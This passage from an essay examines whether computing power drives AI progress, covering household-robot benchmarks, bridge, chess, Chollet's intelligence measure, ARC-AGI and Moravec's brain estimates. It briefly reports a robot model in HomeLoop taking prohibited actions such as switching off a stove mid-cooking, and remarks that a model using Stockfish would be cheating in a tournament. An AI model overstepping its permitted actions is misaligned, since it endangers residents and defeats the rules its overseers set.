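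Robots often complete part of a task without finishing it. *X2Real* (2026) tested four robot-control models on tabletop tasks. One finished fewer than 5% of its tasks but earned 34 points out of 100 for progress towards finishing them. This happens when small errors add up over a long task. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it will complete all 20 steps 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98% of the time.

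In the simulations of *HomeLoop* (2026), Google's Gemma model did worse in unfamiliar homes. It completed 105 of 174 test cases in the house used for the main experiments, but only 73 in ten other homes. It also took actions the rules prohibited, such as switching off the stove while a resident was cooking.

The robot's body can't explain the failures in simulation. For the BEHAVIOR contest, people completed the tasks by remote control with the same simulated robot, taking just under six minutes on average. The robot was physically capable of the work, but nobody had a program that could control it well enough. Real hands are harder to build, though they are improving. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes a home robot with touch sensors and a finely controlled grip that still can't do everyday chores reliably on its own.

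The evidence on compute is mixed. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the largest models for robotic manipulation typically used about 1% of the training compute of the largest AI models in other fields. Many of the best robot models came from laboratories that could afford far more, so Epoch doubted that a shortage of compute was holding robotics back. It suspected the cause was a lack of robot data, and perhaps limits in the robots themselves. Language models can learn from much of the internet, but people have to record demonstrations specially for robots. The contest supplied 1,950 hours of demonstrations for its 100 tasks.

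Yet contest teams wanted more compute. He and colleagues trained their main model for about 7,100 GPU-hours and expected longer training to improve it. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that the 2025 winners had also concluded that longer training would improve their model. After longer training and several other changes, its score on the original 50 tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371, where 1 means completing everything. But these were small teams, and a large laboratory could easily pay for a hundred times as much training. The contestants' shortage of compute therefore doesn't explain why the large laboratories also have no reliable household robot.

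### Bridge

Bridge ought to be a good candidate for the hardware argument, because playing it doesn't require a body and a computer can simulate it with little computation. Four people play in two partnerships. Before playing the cards, the two sides compete to set the trump suit by bidding the number of tricks they promise to win. Partners also use bids to tell each other about their hidden cards, while their opponents listen.

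*Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* (2025) reports "little AI progress for over 25 years" in bridge. The best programs still depend on Partition Search, which Matthew Ginsberg published in 1996. It solves deals in which all four hands are visible, and saves time by treating similar positions as a group. Computers became thousands of times faster in those years, but bridge programs didn't win the kind of victory that chess programs had won in 1997.

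In 2022, NooK, a program from the French start-up NukkAI, outscored eight world champions at one part of bridge, according to Brogan in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*. Noam Brown, who had helped write Libratus and Pluribus, pointed out that NooK did no bidding, which he considered the hardest part of the game. Fortune (2022) also quotes his objection that NooK played against a fixed program, which is much easier than playing with people who adapt.

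Researchers were still measuring new bridge programs against an older one, WBridge5, in September 2026. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested bridge programs that language models had designed. With a small search budget, the programs won 60.1% of the time against versions of themselves that didn't search. They won 72.5% with eight times the budget and 66.5% with sixteen times, though results varied enough between runs that the drop could be chance. More computation helped the programs use their bidding systems, but it could not make up for a bad one. In one of the five runs, a bidding rule repeatedly made the program promise to win all the tricks when it could not, and it lost heavily to WBridge5 even with search.

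Bridge has lacked a good method for bidding and cooperating with a partner, and few people have worked on one. Brown called the game unsolved in 2022 but said he wasn't working on it, and no company has spent on bridge what DeepMind spent on Go. A serious effort might have beaten the champions years ago, so the long delay is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks. But it is still evidence against the idea that good enough hardware lets computers beat the best players without much work on methods.

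### Perhaps these tasks just need more compute

A defender of the hardware argument can reply that driving and housework have higher thresholds than chess, and that machines are only now reaching them. The 2026 household results give this some support. Larchenko and colleagues let OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra control the robot on 14 tasks, and it scored 0.639 against 0.108 for their specially trained model. They had chosen those tasks because Astra did better on them, so the comparison favors Astra. But He and colleagues cite another team whose Astra system attempted all 100 tasks once each and completed 37%, close to their own 41.2%. A general model had almost caught up with one of the best specialist models, but it used a lot of computation. Preparing for and attempting each task took more than 400 minutes on average, compared with six for a person.

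The reply is less convincing for household robots and bridge. If household robots needed only more training compute, laboratories with a hundred times as much available would have a strong reason to use it. They may not know how, which would make this a hardware overhang. Epoch AI expects that progress could speed up if data and robots improve, because so much compute is unused. For bridge, there is no evidence that today's bidding methods would beat champions on a faster machine.

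Defenders of the hardware argument can count a task solved soon after the hardware arrives as confirmation, but they can also explain any failure by saying the threshold was higher than they thought. In 1976 Moravec estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than the human nervous system, and thought engineers could close the gap in a decade. By his figures, matching the nervous system would take about a million MIPS. The largest supercomputers had passed that level by 1998, but by then he put the brain at 100 million MIPS. He may have had good reasons for the new figure, but anyone who had used the old one to forecast human-level machines would have been wrong.

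### What a fair test would need

A forecaster would have to publish the threshold before anyone succeeds, along with the reasoning behind it and the kind of buyer expected to pay. In chess, the Deep Blue team did most of this when it estimated that 150 million positions per second would match Kasparov. Jones did something similar for Hex by predicting results on large boards from small ones. Both had a working method whose improvement they could measure. Rintamaki's *The One Nine Thesis* forecast that robots would reach at least 90% general-purpose reliability at human speed by the end of 2026. In early December that looks very unlikely, but the forecast did not depend on a compute threshold, so its failure would be little evidence for or against the hardware argument.

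The test would also need a full list of tasks, fixed in advance. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) is a good small-scale example because it launched with 100 named tasks in July, more than three months before the deadline, and scored teams on all of them. He and colleagues mention a robot system with a 43.3% success rate, slightly higher than their own, but its makers tested it on six selected tasks. A test of the hardware argument could take its list from an old survey of AI goals or a catalogue of occupations. Somebody who doesn't know how each task turned out should estimate the thresholds, and tasks that nobody has tried hard to automate should be marked separately.

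"Soon" also needs a number. If it means within ten years, a forecaster could misjudge the threshold by a factor of 30 and still seem right, because computing power that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in that time. Some successes would also fall within the window by chance. If the hardware date and the success date both fell at random within the same 40 years, success would come within five years after the hardware about 12% of the time, and within ten years about 22%. To support the hardware argument, the share of tasks solved within the window would have to be clearly higher than that across the whole list, counting the tasks that are still unsolved and those solved before their hardware was supposed to be ready.

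## Why did success at chess not bring general intelligence?

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. Their own program, listed as NSS in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, was meant to reason about positions as a strong player does. In *A Five-Year Plan for Automatic Chess* (1968), the statistician I. J. Good similarly thought a good program would need "essentially the same methods as those used by men". If so, a machine champion would have been useful for far more than chess, because people use those methods for everything else too.

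The idea that playing chess well requires general intelligence seemed reasonable when the only good chess players were people. In 1973 Newell listed what the game involves, including search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the list and accepts it as a description of human players. But people using general abilities to play chess doesn't mean that every good player must have them. Human players also provided evidence against the idea. The history of early AI that Muehlhauser quotes mentions brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional, and brilliant people who play mediocre chess.

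Search then let machines play chess well without most of what was on Newell's list. In February 1996, after Deep Blue's first match with Kasparov, Simon admitted he had not understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would bring computers level with people. The Spokesman-Review reported his admission in *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a reprinted New York Times article.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had been even more explicit, predicting in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to discuss poetry. Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* finding this far-fetched even at the time. By 1996 Hofstadter had changed his mind. "My God, I used to think chess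 required thought," he told the newspaper. He now believed a machine could bypass deep thinking at chess, much as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings, but he said music and literature still required a soul.

In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies because its wings don't flap. Many commentators had called the machine unintelligent because it searched "blindly". McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes from comparing the position with 10,000 others studied in the past. We call it insight because the right comparison just comes to mind, but a computer doing the same would look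 as mechanical as Deep Blue.

McDermott still thought Deep Blue had very little intelligence, because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognize a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. Narrowness is a better objection than blind search, because we can test how many kinds of task a system can do without first agreeing on what thinking is.

### Racing fruit flies

In the mid-1960s the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. Ensmenger explains in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that chess, like the fly, was supposed to be familiar and simple enough to teach researchers about more complex systems.

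John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought chess researchers had wasted this opportunity. In *AI as Sport*, published a month after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997) compared them to imaginary geneticists who decided in 1910 to breed fruit flies for racing. The geneticists would have learned some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

He described three habits of human players that programs would need for harder problems. People consider only promising moves. If a move fails in one position, they suspect it will fail in similar ones. They also divide the board into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and study each part before considering how the parts interact. Early programs used the first two habits, but later programmers dropped them because examining everything produced stronger play. He complained that most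 programs of 1997 spent their time rejecting the same moves millions of times.

Funding may have encouraged this. In the 1970s McCarthy told a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that a student's program for finding checkmates could help in recognizing complex patterns generally. The manager accepted the argument but asked that the dissertation not mention DARPA's support. McCarthy suspected that large companies found chess easier to justify as publicity than as research.

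McCarthy was right that champion programs could manage with far less computation, as Stockfish later showed by searching more selectively. But this didn't make chess programs any more general. McCarthy also wrote that dividing the board into parts was "absolutely necessary for Go", and AlphaGo later beat Lee Sedol without a built-in procedure for dividing the board. Its networks may have learned something similar from millions of positions, but DeepMind did not need to know how people do it. A more scientific study of chess might have taught researchers more about human thought, but it is much less clear that it would have brought general AI any sooner.

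McCarthy also claimed that Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player. That is fair if we count only the positions that players know they have considered. McDermott pointed out that we are unaware of most of what our brains do, so we can't tell from introspection how much computing a grandmaster uses.

Kasparov later took a kinder view of computer chess, arguing that AlphaZero, which taught itself the game, showed that chess was still useful for studying cognition. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he knew of no use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games. Three years later, DeepMind adapted AlphaZero to look for faster ways of multiplying grids of numbers, and it found some. The method transferred to a new subject, but only after researchers had turned the problem into a game with legal moves and a score.

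### What chess leaves out

Chess has exact rules and a clear score, which make search work. It also offers quick results and as much practice as a program's owner can afford. Many everyday tasks lack at least one of these advantages.

Hidden information is a less useful dividing line. The philosopher John Searle told the newspaper in 1996 that chess was mathematically trivial because the players can see everything, unlike in football or war. But poker players can't see each other's cards, and programs that can only play poker have beaten the best of them.

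Slow feedback is a bigger problem, because a faster computer doesn't shorten the wait for real-world results. AlphaZero played 44 million practice games of chess in nine hours. A program learning to run a hospital would have to wait a year to see how its decisions affected patients a year later. With a thousand hospitals each completing one trial a year, it would need 44,000 years to complete as many trials. A simulation would help only if somebody already knew how to simulate patients and staff accurately. The program would also need a goal. Shorter waiting times, fewer deaths and lower costs can conflict, and hospital managers spend much of their time deciding which matters most.

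Even a small change to a familiar task can be hard for a program. McCarthy suggested playing chess on a board 8 squares high and 32 wide. He expected people to play almost as well as usual, because they would divide the board into regions, whereas the programs of 1997 would be unable to search deeply. Transfer was no easier for programs that learned. OpenAI Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Chollet notes that it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to beat it.

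Chollet distinguishes three degrees of this ability to generalize. A program that recognizes cats in new photographs generalizes locally, because the photographs resemble those it learned from. A robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen generalizes broadly, across one area of activity. People can generalize to new kinds of task, which he calls extreme generalization. He also asks whether a situation is new to the developers as well as to the program, because if an engineer foresaw the problem and wrote the solution, the engineer did the generalizing.

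The hardware argument faces a serious difficulty because the compute threshold for chess is the computing power needed for a shortcut that many other tasks don't allow. Faster computers will make more such shortcuts practical, and each success will look like a step towards general AI. But making a chess machine a thousand times faster doesn't help it run a hospital. Chollet argues that a general ability can produce a specific skill, but that there is no clear path from the skill back to the ability.

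*The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog post written when GPT-4 was new, argued that we discover some of these differences only by solving the easier part of a problem. Engineers had to get driverless cars onto real streets before they learned that people would disable them by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Likewise, researchers had to build good chess programs before they could see how little thought chess required. This is a legitimate reason to revise the standard for intelligence after a success, but it could also be used to excuse any number of revisions. The post also argued that language models succeeded mainly at short tasks needing no extended work, and warned against assuming that they would soon do large creative projects. That limit did not last, since by 2026 they were solving mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

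### Skill and the ability to learn

Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, instead of how skilled it already is. In people the two usually go together. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a strong player must have learned it, presumably using abilities that could have helped them learn other things. A machine can instead get its skill from knowledge its makers program in, as with Deep Blue, or from enormous amounts of practice, as with OpenAI Five. Chollet describes both as ways to "buy" skill.

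His extreme example is a table that stores a good action for every situation in a video game. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and takes the action stored for it. With enough entries, the program could play that game superbly, but adding more would never make it better at a different game.

He turned this into a formula using the mathematics of information. In a much simplified form, each task contributes

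(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. "Difficulty of generalizing" means how far the task goes beyond what the system already knew or practiced. Deep Blue would score badly because its designers supplied so much knowledge about chess, and the lookup table because it needs so many examples.

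AlphaZero shows both why the formula is appealing and why it is hard to apply. A person who played 20 games a day for 20 years would play about 146,000, and AlphaZero trained on about 300 times as many. But AlphaZero became stronger than any human and started with little more than the rules, while a human beginner already understands objects, space and competition. We would have to quantify that knowledge before we could say which learned more efficiently.

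Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that children learn better than adults in many respects, so by Chollet's definition people would become less intelligent as they grow up. Part of the problem is that Chollet's formula corrects for prior knowledge as an advantage, while in ordinary speech we often count an adult's knowledge as part of intelligence. Chen also points out that learning speeds change. One student may learn quickly at first and slow down near mastery, while another starts slowly but finishes faster, so which is the better learner depends on the skill level we choose. But Chen is wrong to say that Chollet assumes unlimited data, since Chollet wanted tests to control for data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a more sympathetic reply, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word.

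The choice of definition also affects forecasts. By an economic test, a system that needed vast practice for each job would still count as general AI if its owners could pay for the practice. By Chollet's standard, it might only be a very large collection of narrow programs, each like a chess machine. The two standards would agree more often if jobs kept changing, because repeatedly retraining such an inefficient learner would become expensive.

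To test learning directly, Chollet created a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a rule that changes one pattern of colored squares into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it. He tried to make the puzzles require only the basic knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early. Later versions of the test are harder. According to the *Leaderboard* of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, the third version puts AI systems into unfamiliar interactive environments, where they have to adapt as they go.

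Programs have improved quickly on these tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the foundation's competition on the second version rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Programs may have become much better at learning, or they may have become good at one kind of puzzle, a possibility that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises about the whole approach. Researchers had the same disagreement over chess, although here the individual puzzles were new to the programs.

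The third version of the test also showed how easily we can misread a failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but did badly at the test's simple puzzle games. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level under the foundation's standard setup. OpenAI then changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and could condense a long history. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model completed all six levels with these changes.

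The gap was still large for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. It scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the foundation's standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With OpenAI's setup it scored 99.9%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the higher score to the surrounding software, or "harness". The software mattered, but it could not have solved the games without a capable model. People would use the two together, so it seems reasonable to test them together, provided nobody has tailored the software to the test.

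### Moravec's landscape

Computers beat people at chess decades before any robot could set up the pieces in an unfamiliar room. Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was much easier to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec used evolution to explain why computers found chess easier than seeing and moving. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has had time to make them extremely good at both. Abstract reasoning is very recent, and we are probably bad at it. It feels difficult because our brains are poorly suited to it, while seeing feels easy because a large part of the brain does the work without our noticing. In 1998 Moravec estimated that a person doing general-purpose calculation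 manages less than a millionth of a MIPS (one instruction per second), which even a very slow computer can beat.

Hans Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and computers as a rising flood. The height of each place represents how much computing power a machine needs to match people at that ability. By 1998 the water had covered the lowlands and reached the foothills, and he expected it to reach the peaks last.

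| Ability | Place in the landscape | Machines in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and rote memorization | Lowlands | Far ahead of people for decades |
| Chess | Foothills | Ahead of the champion since 1997 |
| Theorem proving | Foothills | Proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| Locomotion | Peaks | Robots walk, and driverless cars serve parts of some cities |
| Hand-eye coordination | Peaks | Leading teams complete about 40% of simulated household tasks |
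| Social interaction | Peaks | Fluent in writing, but limited in person |

The broad order has held up well. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI proved it while household robots were still failing at most of their chores. In 1998 many people would have expected robots to master the chores first.

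Moravec's map is less accurate in the details. He put theorem proving at about the same height as chess, but nobody proved the Riemann hypothesis until nearly thirty years after Deep Blue's victory. Theorem proving doesn't have a single height because it covers everything from routine logic to the hardest problems in mathematics. The advances in mathematics also came from general models, such as the one that solved the cycle double cover conjecture and could also play Pokémon, rather than from faster versions of the old theorem provers.

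Moravec placed social interaction among the peaks, but language models could hold fluent written conversations years before they could do research in mathematics. His evolutionary explanation can partly account for this, because language is much newer than reading faces or judging mood from movement. The supply of data explains it at least as well, since there is far more writing to train on than there are demonstrations for robots. If data was the main obstacle, then how hard a task is for computers depends on what people happened to record as well as on how much computing the task needs.

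"Humanity's First Exam", which Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026, has 544 questions that people find easy. The five best AI models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer each question and its close variants correctly on repeated tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

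This fits Moravec's paradox, but the 73% is a share of the errors, not of all the questions. A model that gets 96% to 98% of the 544 questions right makes between 11 and 22 errors. If the same share applied to the best models, only about 8 to 16 of those would be errors of perception. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates the weaknesses of AI. By late 2026 perception was still a weak point, but the models had far less trouble with pictures than robots had with dishes.

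The paradox may also seem stronger than it is because people remember the surprising cases and not the ordinary ones. For example, adding two small numbers is easy for both people and machines, and predicting next year's economy is hard for both.

### Can general models play chess?

Early researchers expected a champion chess program to have general intelligence. With language models, we can ask whether a system with broad abilities will also be good at chess, even if no one designed it to play.

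OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, played chess surprisingly well. It was trained to continue text, evidently including many records of chess games. When the computer scientist Mathieu Acher gave it the beginning of a game record to continue, it played at a rating of about 1750, the level of a decent club player. The newer GPT-4 played worse in his tests, although it was better at most other things. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1750 should score about two points in a thousand games against Kasparov at his peak, although ratings from tests like this are only roughly comparable with his.

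Adam Karvonen found evidence that such a model does more than repeat fragments of old games. He trained a small language model only on the text of chess games. As the model processed a game, a simple calculation on the numbers inside the network identified what was on each square about 99% of the time. The model had learned to track the pieces, without being given a board or the rules, because that helped it predict the next move.

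Transformers, the networks behind language models, can play much better when developers train them specifically for chess. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained one to imitate Stockfish's judgements of positions from 10 million games. It chose each move without looking ahead through the possible replies, and reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, but only about 2300 against other programs. Like Deep Blue, it could only play chess, and its training still depended on search because Stockfish had searched the positions to judge them.

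General models from 2025 were much more uneven. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 of them, and many struggled to finish a game or to win consistently against an opponent that moved at random. Some failures came from not following the instructions for making a move, so they are weak evidence of poor chess skill. In August 2025, o3 won the tournament for general models in which Grok 4 kept losing its queen. In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ratings on the platform that had hosted the tournament, well ahead of the previous Gemini models. Those ratings compare AI models only with one another, so they do not show how the leaders would do against grandmasters.

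A general model can learn chess as a by-product of its training, but this takes far more computation than a chess program needs. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1990s desktop computer. Most of a general model's training has nothing to do with chess, and a much more capable model may play worse than a weaker one if its makers include fewer games in the training data or change how it learns. A model's chess rating is therefore a poor guide to its general ability.

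A general model that can write software can also win more easily by using another program, which Deep Blue could not do. It can write an alpha-beta search program, or download Stockfish and play the moves it recommends. This would be cheating in a tournament, but for most practical purposes it is what a sensible person would do.

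## How did Moravec get from chess and the retina to a date for human-level machines?

Hans Moravec used the retina to estimate how much computing a human brain does, then checked the estimate against Deep Blue. To get a date, he asked how soon a computer that powerful would cost $1,000. He didn't expect chess machines themselves to become generally intelligent.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec wrote vision programs for robots, and by 1998 he knew roughly what they could do at a given computer speed. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS it could track a complicated gray patch, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. To extend this scale to people, he needed a part of the nervous system whose job programs could already do, and he chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

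A million nerve fibers leave the retina, and each reports an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to produce one such report. Matching the retina therefore takes

1,000,000 fibers × 10 reports per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If all brain tissue computes as densely as the retina does, the whole brain is worth

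1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

or 10^14 instructions per second. This figure is for efficient programs that get the same results as groups of about a thousand neurons. Moravec thought that simulating every neuron would probably take more.

The multiplication by 100,000 is the shakiest step. It compares volumes, but Moravec also gave the number of neurons, about 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. That ratio is only 1,000, which would put the brain at 1 million MIPS. Anders Sandberg raised the problem in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a collection of objections with Moravec's replies. Sandberg concluded that the estimate might be too small, which must be a slip, since a lower ratio would make it too large. But his second calculation, based on the columns of about 100 neurons that make up the brain's cortex, did give a higher figure. He counted about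 10^14 links between columns, each carrying around 100 signals per second. At one instruction per signal, this comes to 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, because evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, and a large neuron with thousands of connections may do the work of dozens of small ones. He admitted that an estimate based on the retina could be too high or too low. The retina may do more computing per unit of volume than ordinary brain tissue, because vision is important and the retina has to be thin, or it may do less, because the need for transparency ruled out better designs.

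The estimates in this exchange run from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS, a factor of 10,000. Computers would reach the highest estimate about 13 years after the lowest if computing power doubled every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, and about 27 years after if it doubled every two years.

Moravec argued that a humanlike machine would make economic sense only when its "brain" cost about $1,000. A personal computer of 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so it had to become a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings. Counting from 1997, computers would reach that speed in 2017 if speed doubled every year, in 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2037 if it doubled every two years. Moravec expected the hardware to arrive in the 2020s.

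### Checking the brain figure against Deep Blue

Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed

200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second

to do the same work. Moravec rounded this to 3 million MIPS, about one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov, perhaps the best player ever, could apply his brain to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. He therefore took the even match between them as support for the estimate based on the retina.

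But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec worked it out by dividing Deep Blue's computing power by his brain figure, and then judged that the answer sounded reasonable. Other brain figures give other efficiencies, and so do other chess programs. The result changes enormously with Stockfish 8, which needed only about 68 MIPS to play at Kasparov's level in hippke's first experiment:

| Estimate of the brain | MIPS | Kasparov's efficiency, judged by Deep Blue | Kasparov's efficiency, judged by Stockfish 8 |
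|---|---|---|---|
| From the number of neurons | 1 million | 3 times his whole brain | 1 in 15,000 |
| Moravec's figure from 1988 | 10 million | 1 in 3 | 1 in 150,000 |
| Moravec's figure from 1998 | 100 million | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Sandberg's cortical columns | 10 billion | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 150 million |

In 1998, the chess check seemed to rule out an estimate as low as 1 million MIPS for the brain, because playing at Kasparov's level appeared to require 3 million. Stockfish later showed that chess at that level requires less computing power than that.

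One could argue that an efficiency of 1 in 1.5 million is plausible too. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec gave chess as an example of the abstract reasoning he thought people were bad at. He put human general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, which is an efficiency of less than 1 in 10^14. But if 1 in 30, 1 in 1.5 million and 1 in 10^14 are all believable for some mental activity, almost any brain figure would have passed the chess check, so the check can't confirm Moravec's figure.

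When Sandberg counted signals between neurons, Moravec rightly objected that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." By this standard, most of Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second were fuss, since a better program could choose equally good moves by searching far fewer. The retina estimate is open to the same doubt, because 100 instructions per report is what robot programs happened to use. But programmers had much less room to improve a 100-instruction routine than a search through billions of positions, so the retina still gives the better measurement.

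### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec thought progress in AI depended on hardware, and he argued that the field had achieved so little by 1990 because its programs had run at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. Computers became more efficient over that time, but researchers moved to cheaper machines, which cancelled the gain. Moravec (1998) reports in *Power and Presence* that they used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Chess programs still ran on the fastest machines, so he treated chess as a preview of what the rest of AI would do with enough power. From 1990 the power available to individual AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and he credited this growth for the new successes with print and speech.

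The economist Robin Hanson doubted that this showed cause and effect. Chess, image analysis and speech recognition had kept pace with hardware, but Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the obstacle. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program had. Moravec's examples could therefore all be correct and still be weak evidence about the rest of AI.

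Hanson also argued that if progress depended on the computing power available to each researcher, firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest would speed it up. Moravec answered with a simple model. A thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, computing power per dollar doubles every year, and full AI needs 100 million MIPS. They succeed in year 20, when their machines reach that speed. If all but ten lost their jobs and the money went on computers, the hardware would be ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then.

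In the version with a thousand researchers, AI arrives in the same year as the hardware because Moravec assumed that the methods would be ready by then. Hanson replied that the model left out how many experiments researchers would need and what each would cost. He noted that if adding researchers never became less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

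Moravec conceded that other obstacles would appear if somebody suddenly gave a few researchers enormous machines, but he wrote that "under current circumstances" computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". He expected trial and error to supply the methods, since evolution had produced human intelligence in, he estimated, no more than 10^18 survival experiments, including failures. This is a reason to think that trial and error can produce human-level intelligence, but it gives little idea how long engineers would need, and 10^18 experiments is far more than any laboratory could run.

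Moravec also found that a computer's usable speed can fall short of its raw speed. In 1992 he tried to run a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Communication delays between the processors limited the program to about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop computer.

### McCarthy's objection in 1976

Moravec first made the argument as a student at Stanford, where his adviser was John McCarthy. In an essay dated 12 May 1976, Moravec compared the laboratory's PDP-10 computer with the human nervous system. He assumed the visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations to a million-point image, ten times a second. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one operation to one such image, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He also counted the brain's neurons as 40 billion switches, each able to change a thousand times a second, and again found a roughly millionfold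 gap.

McCarthy answered within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He wrote that current ideas in AI might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that existing computers, with good enough programs, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. Both claims imply that the obstacle was a lack of ideas. Yet McCarthy allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

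McCarthy called Moravec's statement that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems "simply false", and proposed testing it by running such a program on a slow computer. By Moravec's figures, fully processing one picture would take 160,000 seconds on the PDP-10, or about 44 hours. McCarthy remarked that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer machine would need only nine hours, so the brute-force solution to vision "should be demonstrable".

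This is a good test because it separates a shortage of hardware from a shortage of methods without waiting for faster machines. Moravec had no such demonstration in 1976, but he had some by 1998. Programs that picked objects out of a cluttered bin took about an hour at 10 MIPS, so they would finish in under four seconds at 10,000 MIPS. Those programs needed only faster hardware to become practical, but nobody had a program for general intelligence that worked at any speed.

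Chess later gave McCarthy some support, since software cut the computing power needed from Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS to 68. But 68 MIPS is far more than a PDP-10 had, and his claim about existing computers looks doubtful for general intelligence. The laboratory's machine had a little over a megabyte of memory, and nobody has come close to fitting broad knowledge and good vision into so little. His other claim is better supported. By 2026 a single AI chip could do more than a billion times as many operations per second as the PDP-10, but researchers had also replaced most of the methods of 1976, so hardware alone did not produce the improvement.

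### The forecasts of 1976, 1988 and 1998

Moravec's forecasts are easy to misreport because some dates are for hardware and others are for what machines would do with it. His 1976 date was for hardware. He expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain by about 1986. A revised version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), came closer to forecasting the intelligence itself, saying that such a system could provide the means for human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

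No government or company started a crash program. Moravec (1998) recalls in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that in later versions of the article he projected that multimillion-dollar computers would reach human competence in twenty years, around 2000.

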